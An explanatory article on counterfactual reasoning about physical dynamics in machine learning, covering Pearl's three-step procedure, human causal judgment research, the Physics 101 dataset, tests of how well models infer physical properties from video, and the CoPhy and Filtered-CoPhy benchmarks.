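# Counterfactual reasoning about physical dynamics in machine learning

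## What a counterfactual question about physics asks

Counterfactual reasoning about physical dynamics means working out how a physical event would have gone if one thing about it had been different. For example, a ball rolls across a table, grazes a second ball, then hits a third and knocks it off the edge. Would the third ball still have fallen if the first had been moving more slowly, or if the second had not been there? People often answer questions like these, though not always correctly. Machine learning researchers use them to test trained models. They show a model an event, usually as video, specify a change, and compare the model's answer with what happens under that change.

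The observed run is the event as the model saw it, and the altered run is the same event after a change. The change is an intervention, which means that someone outside the system removes, moves or replaces an object and then leaves the physics alone. The format of the answer varies. *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) asked models for the positions of blocks and balls in the altered run, while *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) asked multiple-choice questions about which collisions would happen if one object were missing.

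A model can forecast ordinary video fairly well by learning what usually follows what. Counterfactual questions are harder because the answer can depend on facts about the particular event that no single image of it shows, so the model has to infer them from how the event unfolded.

### One equation, three questions

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of actions that nobody took, has a compact way of writing a physical event:

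next state = F(state, action, hidden quantities)

In symbols, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ). The paper's running example is a boat. The state sₜ is the boat's position, the action aₜ is the heading its pilot picks, and the hidden quantity εₜ is a current that nobody on board can see. F is the mechanics that turn these into the boat's next position, and it is the same on every trip. A dynamics model is a learned or hand-written function used in place of F.

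Prediction concerns what is likely to come next, given the state and given that the pilot steers as usual: P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ).

An interventional question concerns what happens if someone imposes a heading a′, written P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, do(aₜ = a′)). The do() notation comes from Judea Pearl and marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. Suppose the pilot heads east only on calm days. The logbook then shows hardly any drift on eastward trips, and a reader would expect hardly any on the next one. But if someone orders the pilot east on a randomly chosen day, the boat may drift a good deal.

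A counterfactual question is about how a completed trip would have gone if the pilot had chosen differently. If the pilot headed north and the boat ended up at a known spot, where would it have ended up on heading a′ in the same current? The answer is F(sₜ, a′, εₜ), where εₜ is the current during the actual trip. The boat's end point is evidence about that current, whereas an interventional answer averages over all the currents the boat might have met. If the boat missed the harbour, counterfactual answers help distinguish a badly chosen heading from an unlucky current.

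Interventional and counterfactual answers can differ completely. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, describes a player who wins a dollar for correctly guessing a fair coin toss and loses a dollar otherwise. A player made to say "heads" wins half the time, as does one made to say "tails", so the choice has no effect on average. But a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost.

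Some of the hidden quantities in the equation are temporary disturbances, like the current or a gust of wind. Others are lasting properties of the objects, such as mass, friction and electric charge. A quantity of this second kind is a hidden property if it affects motion but cannot be seen in a single frame. For example, two balls of the same size and colour look alike in a photograph even if one weighs three times as much as the other, and a viewer needs to see a collision or a push to tell them apart. Baradel and colleagues call such quantities "confounders", which can mislead because statisticians normally use that word for something that influences both a treatment and its outcome.

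### Pearl's three steps

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out a procedure for answering counterfactual questions about any system that equations of this kind describe:

1. Abduction: use the observed outcome to update the probabilities of the hidden quantities.
2. Action: override the equation that normally sets the thing in question, and leave every other equation as it was.
3. Prediction: run the changed system forward with the updated hidden quantities.

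A counterfactual question keeps what the observed run revealed about the hidden quantities, but not the run's outcome. Pearl illustrates this with a familiar pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because it keeps the fact that Kennedy died. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because it is about a rerun of history without Oswald's shot, in which Kennedy might not die. Similarly, a ball that fell off the table in the observed run may stay on it in the altered run.

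A collision between two balls shows the arithmetic. A 1 kg ball moves at 2 m/s towards a ball at rest and hits it head-on. The collision is elastic, so no energy goes into heat or dents. The resting ball has a mass of either 1 kg or 3 kg, with equal odds, and looks the same either way. Conservation of momentum and energy gives the speed at which it leaves:

exit speed = 2m₁v₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mass and speed of the incoming ball, and m₂ is the mass of the resting one.

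| Mass of the resting ball | Exit speed if the first ball comes at 2 m/s | Exit speed if it comes at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 2 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 3 kg | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Average over equal odds | 1.5 m/s | 3 m/s |

In the observed run, the second ball leaves at 1 m/s. How fast would it have left if the first ball had come in at 4 m/s? The first step, abduction, uses the observed exit speed to infer the mass. Only a mass of 3 kg allows an exit speed of 1 m/s, so the probability of that mass rises from one half to 1. The second step, action, sets the incoming speed to 4 m/s. The third step, prediction, applies the formula, which gives an exit speed of 2 m/s.

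Someone who knows the physics perfectly but skips the first step answers 3 m/s. That is the best average guess for a new collision at 4 m/s, but it is a poor answer here because the second ball never leaves at 3 m/s, whatever its mass. The error comes entirely from ignoring what happened.

Real observations usually leave some uncertainty. If the video were blurry and left only an 80% chance that the ball weighs 3 kg, the same steps would give 2 m/s with probability 0.8 and 4 m/s with probability 0.2, which averages to 2.4 m/s. The first step produces a probability distribution, which in the original example contained only one possible value.

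In a benchmark, how much a correct answer proves about a model depends a good deal on which change the question makes. In the example, the exit speed is proportional to the incoming speed as long as the masses are fixed, so a model that had learned only "double the input, double the output" would get from the observed 1 m/s to the correct 2 m/s without any notion of mass. If the question instead replaced the first ball with a 2 kg ball still moving at 2 m/s, the correct answer would be 1.6 m/s, and doubling the observed speed would be wrong.

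The example also came with everything that abduction needs, namely the collision formula and the starting odds for the mass. Pearl uses a match and a fire to show how much a counterfactual answer can depend on such odds. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and each is present in half of all rooms. In a room known only to have no fire, the chance that a struck match would have started one equals the chance that oxygen is present. If match and oxygen occur independently, the absence of fire lowers that chance to one in three. If they always occur together, no fire means no oxygen, so the chance is zero. Striking matches in randomly chosen rooms starts a fire half the time in both cases, so this experiment cannot distinguish them. *Counterfactual World Models* contains a proof of the more general result that, without further assumptions, no amount of data about what did happen can determine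 what would have happened.

### Running the event forward

For two balls and one collision, the third step is a single formula. For a falling tower or a table full of balls, it is a rollout, in which the dynamics model takes the state of the scene and predicts the state a moment later, then takes its own output as the next input, repeating until the event ends. Six seconds at five frames a second requires thirty applications of the model, and each one passes its errors on to the next. If each application enlarged an existing error by a tenth, thirty of them would enlarge it about seventeen times. Collisions can enlarge errors more, since a ball that passes a centimetre to the left may miss the other ball altogether.

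The model also needs a way to represent the scene. Video arrives as a grid of pixels. An object-centric representation replaces the grid with a list of objects, each with its own features, such as position, velocity, shape and perhaps an estimate of its mass. This suits counterfactual questions because a program can remove a ball by deleting its entry from the list. With only pixels, the program would have to find the ball, erase it and paint in whatever was behind it before simulating any physics. Yi and colleagues concluded that a system needs both an object-centric representation and a dynamics model to answer causal questions about video.

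### How people judge causes

The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and his collaborators think that people do something close to this whenever they say that one thing caused another. *How, whether, why*, a 2015 paper by Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, concerns clips of colliding billiard balls. On their account, a viewer judging whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate takes in what happened, imagines the scene without ball A, simulates where B would have gone, and calls A a cause to the degree that B would have missed. This is "whether" causation, which tests whether the outcome would still occur if the object were removed. An object is a "how" cause if nudging it slightly would make the outcome come about in a slightly different way. Suppose one ball strikes a middle ball, which knocks a third through the gate, but the first would have hit the third and sent it through anyway.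 The middle ball then affected how the third went in, but not whether it did. Both 2019 benchmarks cite this work. Yi and colleagues took it as an inspiration for their questions, and Baradel and colleagues borrowed its two terms, more loosely, for a network that first estimates whether each block moves and then how.

The account is well supported for scenes with few balls. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024), a review, reports that across 18 clips, one group's ratings of whether ball A caused the outcome had a correlation of .96 with another group's ratings of what would have happened without A. This correlation could still come from something visible in the collisions, and rival theories explain causal judgments by the forces between the objects alone. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues,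 2021) therefore compared pairs of clips with identical collisions that differed only in what would have happened to ball B without A. Judgments within a pair differed sharply, which a theory based only on the actual forces cannot explain. Eye-tracking also supports the account. When people judged causation, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when they only had to judge where a ball went.

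People also distinguish counterfactual questions from hypothetical ones. Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, asked some viewers whether ball B would go through the gate if A weren't there, and others whether it would have gone through if A hadn't been there. A block in front of the gate sometimes moved, so the two questions could have different answers. Only answers to the second question predicted what people called a cause.

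In *Causal judgments in complex situations* (2026), Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg showed people scenes with up to twelve balls. On a scale from 0 to 100, average certainty about whether B would have gone in without A fell from about 90 with two balls to 62 with twelve, and people's answers matched the simulation model's less closely. Judgments of "how" were less affected by the added balls, and on their own they predicted causal judgments nearly as well as "whether" and "how" judgments together. In crowded scenes, people may stop simulating the alternative and instead track which ball touched which, so human performance is a doubtful benchmark for such scenes.

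### Why the tests use simulators

All of this research depends on knowing what would have happened, which is ordinarily impossible. In Pearl's medical example, some patients who recovered under treatment would have recovered without it, but no experiment can measure how many, because nobody can put the same patient through the same illness twice.

A physics simulator holds the complete starting state of an event, including masses and friction that the viewer never sees, so a researcher can change one part of that state, keep the rest the same and run the event again. To find out where a ball would have gone, Gerstenberg and colleagues removed one of the other balls and reran the engine that had generated their clips. Baradel and colleagues used the same hidden values in their observed and altered runs. Anything random has to stay the same as well. *What is a counterfactual*, an introductory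 essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a dice game: to say how the game would have gone after a different move, one must know whether the player would have got the same roll. In a simulator, the researcher can keep the randomness the same by saving the random numbers and reusing them.

Simulators can also generate thousands of such pairs. This paired data consists of training examples that record the outcome of the same event with and without a change. The recorded outcome is true of the simulator, but real balls may behave differently.

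A real video records only one run. Filming another attempt does not show the counterfactual outcome, because a second throw leaves the hand at a slightly different angle and with a slightly different spin, so its outcome answers an interventional question. How much this matters depends on the hidden quantity. Mass stays the same, so someone who still has the two balls from the example can send the first one in at 4 m/s and get very nearly the counterfactual answer. A gust of wind cannot be reproduced on request, and someone who has only the video cannot repeat anything. The video can still be used for abduction, because the way objects slide, bounce and collide carries information about their masses and friction.

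## Physics 101: learning hidden properties from real video

Physics 101 is a collection of 17,408 video clips of real objects sliding, colliding, bouncing, sinking and hanging from springs. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2016) used it to train a network to estimate mass, density and other hidden properties without giving it the correct values. This is roughly abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps for answering counterfactual questions, attempted on filmed objects instead of simulated ones.

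The collection covers 101 objects in 15 kinds of material, including dough, porcelain, hollow rubber and metal coins. There are four set-ups:

- **Ramp:** an object starts on a slope of 10° or 20°. It may stay put, or it may slide down and hit a box of cardboard or foam.
- **Spring:** an object hangs from one of two springs of different stiffness.
- **Fall:** an object drops onto foam, glass, metal, a wooden table or a woollen rug.
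- **Liquid:** an object drops into water and floats or sinks.

The researchers recorded each object's mass and volume to check the network's estimates. They repeated each set-up three to ten times because the way an object lies or a rough patch on the surface can change the result. They ran 4,352 trials in total, each with three colour recordings and one depth recording.

### How the network learns mass without labels

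A tracking program follows the moving object and measures what anyone could see, such as how fast it slides or how far it stretches the spring. The network learns from those measurements in four steps:

1. Two small image networks look at a cropped picture of the object. One outputs 15 numbers for how likely each material is, and the other outputs a volume.
2. Further layers turn the material numbers into a density, a friction coefficient and a bounciness, using values for each material that the network learns. They multiply density by volume to get mass.
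3. Fixed formulas from mechanics turn these properties into a prediction of something that the tracker measured.
4. Training compares the prediction with the measurement and adjusts the earlier layers to shrink the difference.

The formulas are standard. Bounciness here means the coefficient of restitution, C, which is the speed at which two objects separate after an impact divided by the speed at which they came together.

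| Event | Formula | What the tracker measures | What the network can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding down a ramp at angle θ | a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ) | acceleration a | friction coefficient μ |
| Collision of objects A and B | C = (v_B − v_A) / (u_A − u_B) | speeds before (u) and after (v) | bounciness C |
| Hanging from a spring of stiffness k | kX = mg | stretch X | mass m |
| Falling from height H | C = √(h/H) | bounce height h | bounciness C |
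| Sinking in water of density d_w | (d − d_w)g = da | acceleration a | density d |

Suppose the network guesses that an object has a mass of 100 g, and the object hangs from a spring with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre. The spring formula predicts a stretch of 4.9 cm. If the tracker measures 10 cm, training pushes the mass estimate up towards 204 g. The spring clip alone cannot show whether the density or the volume was too low, but a clip of the same object in water can help. If it sinks with half the acceleration of free fall, the last formula makes it twice as dense as water, so its volume must be about 102 cm³. (The formula ignores drag, so it will tend to make real objects look less dense than they are.)

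"Without labels" therefore means only that the network isn't given the masses and densities. Its designers still supplied much of the physics by writing the formulas by hand and choosing which one applies to each clip.

### Results

Wu and colleagues scored most estimates by their correlation with the true values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what a constant guess would get. In the hardest test, the network had never seen the objects before:

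| Quantity, for unseen objects | Network with built-in laws, no labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.26 | 0.67 with training on measured values |
| Density | 0.33 | 0.65 with training on measured values |
| Volume | 0.30 | 0.61 with training on measured values |
| Distance moved after a collision | 0.33 | 0.21 for a plain network trained on outcomes |
| Bounce height | 0.23 | 0.15 for a plain network trained on outcomes |

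These results are weak. A correlation of 0.26 means the estimates account for about 7% of the variation in mass (on the logarithmic scale the researchers used). The figures are also uncertain, because the test set was 5% of the objects, or about five.

The built-in laws slightly improved predictions of outcomes. The network with these laws was right 84% of the time about whether an unseen object would float, compared with 81% for the plain network and 70% for a constant guess. In another test, the researchers trained the network on everything except falls and then had it predict bounce heights. It scored 0.16, about the same as a plain network that had trained on falls, so what it learned about bounciness from ramp collisions carried over a little.

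People were not much better than the network at the one task they tried. Thirty online workers per case watched an object slide until it hit a box, then marked where the box would end up. For the cardboard box, their average error score was 68.2, against 70.1 for the network and 115.4 for always guessing the average distance. For the foam box, the scores were 80.1 for people, 81.1 for the network and 98.3 for guessing the average.

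### Appearance and motion

The network uses motion only during training. Once trained, it estimates an object's properties from its picture, so it gives two identical-looking balls the same mass even after a collision that shows which is heavier. Its learned knowledge is closer to the prior probabilities in Pearl's procedure (how much objects that look like this usually weigh) than to abduction from a particular event.

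An earlier model by some of the same researchers comes closer to abduction. In *Galileo*, Wu, Yildirim and colleagues filmed about 100 objects on the same kind of ramp and fitted a physics engine to each clip separately. Their program guesses the mass and friction of both objects, simulates the slide and collision, and compares the simulated speeds with the tracked ones. It then alters a guess and tries again, favouring guesses that fit better. After 75 rounds from each of 16 starting points, it keeps the best fit. Galileo was about as accurate as people at judging which of two colliding objects was heavier.

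The researchers then used Galileo's estimates as training labels for an image network. The network's mass estimates for unseen objects had a correlation of 0.44 with the true masses, compared with 0.71 for a network trained on measured masses.

Later work still focused on motion but dropped the hand-written laws. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Latent Physical Properties Using Perception-Prediction Networks*, trained one network to summarise how objects had interacted and another to predict their next movements from that summary. The summaries contained information about the objects' mass and bounciness, although the training data did not label either. *Physion++* (2023) is a benchmark of scenes in which a model has to infer such properties from motion before it can predict the outcome correctly.

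### The same object on another ramp

Physics 101 has clips of the same object under different conditions, such as a gentler slope, a different spring or a foam box in place of a cardboard one. These are the closest it comes to counterfactuals, because no clip shows an altered version of another run.

Wu and colleagues tried a test of this kind with Galileo. They showed people a collision on the 20° ramp, then the first frame of a clip with the same object on the 10° ramp, and asked whether it would slide. In principle, the first clip contains most of the information needed to answer. An object that accelerates at 1 m/s² down the 20° ramp has a friction coefficient of about 0.26, and any object with a coefficient above 0.18 should stay still on the 10° ramp. Yet both people and Galileo scored at chance, and both predicted movement too often. One possible reason is that the first clip shows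 sliding friction, while an object at rest must overcome static friction, which is usually higher. The researchers left the explanation to future work.

A second clip can substitute for an altered run only to the extent that the hidden quantities stay the same. Mass and density do, but friction and bounciness depend on both materials in contact, so a ball's bounce on glass is rather weak evidence of how it would bounce on a woollen rug. Changing the slope or the spring is therefore a fairly clean intervention, but changing the surface introduces a new unknown.

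Temporary disturbances, such as an unusually square hit on the box, do not carry over to a second clip. This hardly matters if repeats of a set-up all end in nearly the same way, but it may matter quite a bit in Physics 101. Even after the network had trained on other trials of the same objects, its predictions of how far things moved had a correlation of only 0.42 with the true distances. Some of that shortfall surely comes from the network's errors, but some may come from real variation between repeats.

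The scenes are also too simple for many interesting counterfactual questions. They contain at most two objects, so removing the one that slides leaves the other where it was. CoPhy later used a simulator to show what actually happens when a scene is altered, which question sets on everyday video still lack.

### How well current models read physical quantities

A model needs to know an object's hidden physical properties to answer counterfactual questions about real video. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested inferring the elasticity of bouncing balls, the viscosity of spreading liquids and the friction of sliding objects from video. They trained on simulated clips and tested on both simulated and real ones. For the real clips, they measured friction by dragging each object with a spring gauge, took viscosities from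 reference tables, and calculated elasticity from drop and bounce heights using the same formula as Physics 101.

The table shows correlations with the true values. The "direct measurement" column gives results for a method that tracks the relevant motion with some human help, so it indicates how much information about the properties the clips contain. V-JEPA 2 learned from video without labels, and the researchers trained a small add-on to estimate the properties from its internal features. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are vision-language models, which take in video frames and text and answer in text.

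| Property | Direct measurement, real clips | V-JEPA 2, simulated / real | GPT-4o, simulated / real | Gemini 2.5 Pro, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.37 | 0.19 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.24 |
| Viscosity | 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.55 | −0.06 / 0.60 |
| Friction | 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.21 | 0.07 / 0.38 | 0.01 / 0.12 |

V-JEPA 2 did well on clips like those in its training set and much worse on real ones. Its friction score rose from 0.21 to 0.73 after extra training on real clips of other objects, so its features contained useful information.

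The vision-language models show the opposite pattern, scoring better on real clips. Zhan and colleagues suspect that these models recognise the liquid or object and recall what it is usually like. The Physics 101 network used much the same shortcut. It works for maple syrup and coffee, but not for simulated liquids that differ only in how they flow. Mass seems to be hard too. In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) filmed real objects of known mass and concluded that vision-language models could not yet estimate it reliably.

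*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models have the more basic ability to measure size, speed and acceleration. In Physics 101, a tracker measured the motion. QuantiPhy has 3,355 questions about 569 short videos, and each question comes with one known fact. For example, if a billiard ball is 57.4 mm wide and spans 50 pixels, then a ball that crosses 400 pixels in a second is moving at about 46 cm/s. Answers can earn partial credit, and one that is off by 25% earns 70 points out of 100.

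GPT-5.1 scored 53.1, the highest of 21 models, and people scored 55.6. But people judged by eye, and a program with exact pixel positions could in theory score far higher than either.

Li and colleagues tested how much the models used the video by removing it. On a subset of 161 questions, GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 39.0 and Grok 4.1's fell from 47.5 to 44.3, while GPT-5's rose from 34.2 to 50.8. GPT-5.1 could therefore get more than two-thirds of its score from the text alone, by guessing ordinary sizes and speeds.

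In another test, the researchers kept the video but multiplied the known fact by a factor between 0.001 and 700, which changes the correct answer by the same factor. GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60.9 to 29.9. Li and colleagues call this a counterfactual test, but it makes a false statement about the observed events instead of asking about different ones. It is also less convincing than removing the video, because there is good reason to distrust a claim that a car is 5,670 metres long. On the project's web page, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fault GPT-5.1 for accepting that length and calculating with it, although the test rewards doing so. More tellingly, they report on the same page that GPT-5.1 often gives an acceleration close to standard gravity for falling objects, even when the clip shows a different acceleration.

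Newer systems measure physical properties better when they separate describing a scene from measuring it. In an approach close to Galileo's, *SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list the objects present and the law of motion each follows, then a fitting procedure to find the sizes and speeds that match the video. SceneRuler scored 70.9 on QuantiPhy's validation questions, against 62.4 for the strongest alternative. The fit determined the requested quantity in only 47 of 158 questions, and on those the system scored 78.1.

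Hidden properties remain much harder to infer. In *PhySimCode*, Kundu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to watch a simulated clip, list its physical parameters and write a program that reproduces it. The best of ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly named a parameter and came within 20% of its value in 7.7% of cases. Perfect scores may be impossible because some parameters can have no visible effect in a video. For example, the mass of a simple pendulum does not affect its swing.

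Kundu and colleagues also tested four newer models on ten hard clips with 77 parameters in total. They recovered 14 parameters with Claude Fable 5.1, 10 with Kimi K3, 7 with Grok 4.6 and 4 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with between 2 and 5 for the older models. Yet GPT-6 Astra's videos were the closest to the originals on one of the two similarity measures. A program with the wrong masses or friction can reproduce the observed run convincingly and still get an altered run wrong, because those errors may only start to matter once something in the scene changes.

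## CoPhy: predicting the altered run from the observed one

CoPhy is a benchmark of paired simulated scenes. Each pair has an observed run and an altered run in which one object starts somewhere else or is missing, while all hidden properties stay the same. A model receives the first frame of the observed run (A), the frames that followed (B) and the first frame of the altered run (C). It has to predict the position of every object at every moment in the rest of the altered run (D).

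For example, A might show a tower of three blocks, and B might show it collapsing to the left. In C, the top block sits a little further to the right, and the model must predict where the blocks go. Baradel and colleagues got the exact answer by rerunning the simulator from C. Because the answer is a set of coordinates, a model can't do well by guessing between a few options, as it might in CLEVRER.

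Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, rated CoPhy the most rigorous of 16 benchmarks at testing causal understanding of a scene, mainly because it includes properties such as mass, which become apparent only when objects interact. But it takes some work to establish how much models rely on those properties to score well.

### Scenes and hidden properties

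There are three scenarios:

| Scenario | Objects | Hidden properties | Possible changes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block towers | 3 or 4 stacked cubes, at rest at the start | Mass (1 or 10) and friction (0.5 or 1) of each block; sideways gravity (−1, 0 or 1) along each of two axes | Move or remove a block | 146,000 experiments from 73,000 layouts |
| Balls | 2 to 6 moving balls | Mass and friction of each ball, with the same values as above | Move or remove a ball | 100,000 experiments from 50,000 layouts |
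| Collisions | One moving object and one at rest, either balls or cylinders | Mass and friction of each object, with the same values as above | Move an object | 40,000 experiments from 20,000 layouts |

A sideways gravity of 1 has the same effect as tilting the table by about 6°, assuming the units are metres per second squared and downward gravity is normal. That tilt can easily topple a badly stacked tower. With four blocks, there are 2,304 possible combinations of masses, friction coefficients and gravity.

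Baradel and colleagues call these properties "confounders" in the sense that they are a hidden common cause of both outcomes, B and D.

To prevent models from ignoring the hidden properties, Baradel and colleagues required that every scene have at least two combinations of hidden values that lead to clearly different motion. They also balanced the towers so that about half of the altered ones stay standing. They conclude that a model must estimate the hidden properties to do the task, but their checks don't quite guarantee this. Although the checks show that other hidden values could have changed the outcome, they don't establish how large an error a model would make by ignoring the properties, or whether the observed run contains enough information to infer them.

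### How CoPhyNet works

CoPhyNet is the model that Baradel and colleagues built for the task. It borrows from the interaction network, a 2016 design by Peter Battaglia and colleagues for learning how objects affect each other. An interaction network treats a scene as a graph in which each object is a node and each pair of objects is a link. One small network, f, looks at two objects and computes the effect of one on the other. A second, g, combines these effects with what the network already has about the object. In CoPhyNet's version,

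effect on object k = average of f(oₖ, oⱼ) over the other objects j

new description of k = g(oₖ, effect on k, average effect in the scene)

where oₖ is the current description of object k. Every pair of objects shares the same f, so the network still works if someone adds or removes a ball.

CoPhyNet has four stages:

1. An image network estimates the 3D position of each object in each frame.
2. A graph network of the kind just described goes through A and B frame by frame and adds information about the other objects to each object's description.
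3. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, reads these descriptions in order. Each object has its own memory, and the last state of that memory stands for the object's hidden properties.
4. A second graph network and a second recurrent network start from the positions in C. They use the stored states to predict how far each object moves by the next frame, then repeat this to produce a rollout.

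The third stage corresponds to abduction, replacing A with C to action, and the fourth stage to prediction. CoPhyNet never receives the true masses, friction or gravity. It learns from paired data by comparing its predictions with the recorded positions in D, so the stored states come to hold whatever information helps it predict those positions.

The fourth stage also includes a gate, because many blocks don't move at all:

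next position = current position + σ((1 − s)/λ) × predicted step

Here s is a score for how stable the object is, λ is a constant that controls how sharply the gate switches, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A high stability score brings the gate close to 0, so the block stays where it is. The network updates the score at every step because a block that is stable at first can lose its support later.

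The graph network matters most when the number of objects changes between training and testing. Replacing it with a plain network barely raised the error on towers of three blocks, from 0.285 to 0.289. But for models trained on three blocks and tested on four, the replacement raised the error from 0.478 to 0.764.

### Prediction errors

Baradel and colleagues compared CoPhyNet with two copying baselines. "Copy C" predicts that every object stays where it is in C, and "Copy B" predicts that the altered run goes exactly like the observed one. They also trained an interaction network that predicts D from the positions after the change, without using the observed run, and gave a second version of this network the true hidden properties.

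The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted positions, averaged over the run. Lower is better, and errors are comparable only within a scenario.

| Test | Copy C | Copy B | Interaction network | Interaction network with true properties | CoPhyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 0.470 | 0.601 | 0.318 | 0.296 | 0.294 |
| 4 blocks | 0.735 | 0.852 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.453 |
| 4 blocks, after training on 3 | 0.754 | 0.846 | 0.524 | 0.467 | 0.482 |
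| 4 balls | 6.538 | 2.688 | 4.785 | 2.069 | 1.978 |
| 6 balls, after training on 4 | 6.045 | 2.488 | 4.661 | 2.564 | 1.899 |
| Collisions | 4.370 | 0.665 | 0.701 | 0.332 | 0.173 |
| Moving cylinders, after training on moving spheres | 4.245 | 0.481 | 0.715 | 0.435 | 0.220 |

CoPhyNet beats the plain interaction network in every test and usually beats the one given the true properties. It also performs well with numbers of objects and combinations of hidden values that were not in its training data. Another baseline, the Neural Physics Engine, uses only neighbouring objects and scores about the same as the interaction network.

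The 0.294 for blocks comes from a version of CoPhyNet trained on true positions. Training on positions estimated from images gave 0.309, only 3% below the interaction network's result. But the interaction network had true positions in both training and testing, while CoPhyNet had to estimate them from images during testing.

### People did worse than copying

Baradel and colleagues also asked 100 online workers to predict where the blocks of a three-block tower would end up. Each worker did 20 assignments and had ten seconds to click on the final positions. In one condition they saw only C, and in the other they saw the observed run first.

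| Predictor | Average error in pixels |
|---|---|
| People who saw only C | 58.6 |
| People who saw A, B and C | 54.5 |
| Copy B | 49.0 |
| CoPhyNet without the observed run | 37.8 |
| Copy C | 32.8 |
| CoPhyNet | 28.3 |

Seeing the observed run helped people a little. Their answers suggest that they simply expected the second tower to stand if the first had stood and to fall if it had fallen.

CoPhyNet has a lower pixel error than people do, which the CoPhy paper describes as superhuman performance, but so does copying C, which involves no reasoning about physics. Pixel error penalises bold guesses. Suppose a block stays put half the time and otherwise lands 100 pixels to the left or right, with equal odds. Someone who always knows whether it will fall, but has to guess the side, makes an average error of 50 pixels, the same as someone who always says it will stay put. People who correctly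 expect a tower to fall can therefore score worse than a rule that never predicts a fall.

CoPhyNet had also trained on tens of thousands of these towers with the right answers. It is more useful to compare CoPhyNet with and without the observed run, since only the version given the observed run did better than copying C.

### Hidden properties or hidden velocities?

Baradel and colleagues attribute CoPhyNet's lead to the hidden properties that it infers from the observed run. But the observed run also reveals each ball's starting velocity, which is random. If the altered run keeps these velocities, a model that has seen A and B can work out which way each ball is heading, which it couldn't do from C alone because C is a single frame.

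The CoPhy paper mentions velocities among the things that A and B may reveal, but leaves them out of its lists of hidden properties. *Filtered-CoPhy* (Janny, Baradel and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the benchmark, adds starting velocities to the list for balls and collisions. The distinction affects what the benchmark shows, because a model can infer velocity from the movement of one object but usually has to observe objects interacting to infer their masses. Melnik and colleagues praised CoPhy for testing the second kind of inference.

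CoPhyNet's lead over the interaction network is smallest for towers, which begin at rest, so starting velocities can't matter. Its error is 8% lower with three blocks and 13% lower with four, compared with 59% lower with four balls and 75% lower in collisions.

In collisions, CoPhyNet's error is about half that of the interaction network given the true properties (0.173 against 0.332). If knowing mass and friction explained CoPhyNet's lead, supplying them to the interaction network should have closed most of the gap. With four balls, even copying B gives a much lower error than the interaction network (2.688 against 4.785). Copying requires no knowledge of mass or friction, but it preserves each ball's initial direction.

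One result doesn't fit this explanation as well. Giving the interaction network the true properties reduced its error with four balls from 4.785 to 2.069, almost as low as CoPhyNet's. That is surprisingly low for a model with no information about where the balls are heading. Perhaps the "true properties" included velocities in this scenario, or the baselines could obtain velocities in some other way. A baseline explicitly given C and the starting velocities, but not the masses or friction, would show how much the hidden properties add.

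The towers are a better test of the original claim. On validation data, Baradel and colleagues compared CoPhyNet with models that don't look at the observed run:

| Information available | Error, 3 blocks | Error, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0.349 | 0.552 |
| C and the observed run (CoPhyNet) | 0.285 | 0.478 |
| C and the true hidden properties | 0.248 | 0.410 |

With three blocks, the observed run gave CoPhyNet about 63% of the benefit of knowing the true properties, and with four, about 52%. CoPhyNet was also better than a network that saw only C at predicting whether each block would stay put. With three blocks, it was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for that network and 85.4% for one that also had the true properties. Always predicting "stays put" would be right 71.0% of the time, so the gain is modest.

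Some of this gain could come from gravity alone. If the first tower toppled to the left, the second may well be under the same leftward pull. Inferring that pull is an easy kind of abduction, which a model can do without knowing the mass of any block.

The researchers tested whether CoPhyNet also picks up mass and friction by freezing the trained network and fitting a linear classifier to the states that represent hidden properties. Each block has one of two masses and one of two friction coefficients, so random guessing gets both right 25% of the time. The classifier got both right 65.7% of the time with three blocks and 68.9% with four. Perfect information about only one of the two properties would give a score of about 50%, so the states must contain information about both. However, this doesn't show how much the predictor uses that information.

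### Filtered-CoPhy: removing questions without an answer

A tower that stands still for six seconds reveals very little about the masses of its blocks. If a change makes the tower fall in the altered run, the blocks will hit each other, and where they land may depend on those masses. In that case, nobody could reliably predict where they land from the observed run, even with perfect knowledge of physics. Janny and colleagues found that CoPhy allows cases like this, and they built Filtered-CoPhy to exclude them.

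Their condition is that any two sets of hidden values that give the same observed run must also give the same altered run. Write ψ(A, z) for the run that starts from frame A with hidden values z. Then, for every alternative set of values z′,

ψ(A, z) = ψ(A, z′) ⇒ ψ(C, z) = ψ(C, z′)

The condition can hold even if a viewer can't work out every mass, as long as the unknown masses don't affect the answer.

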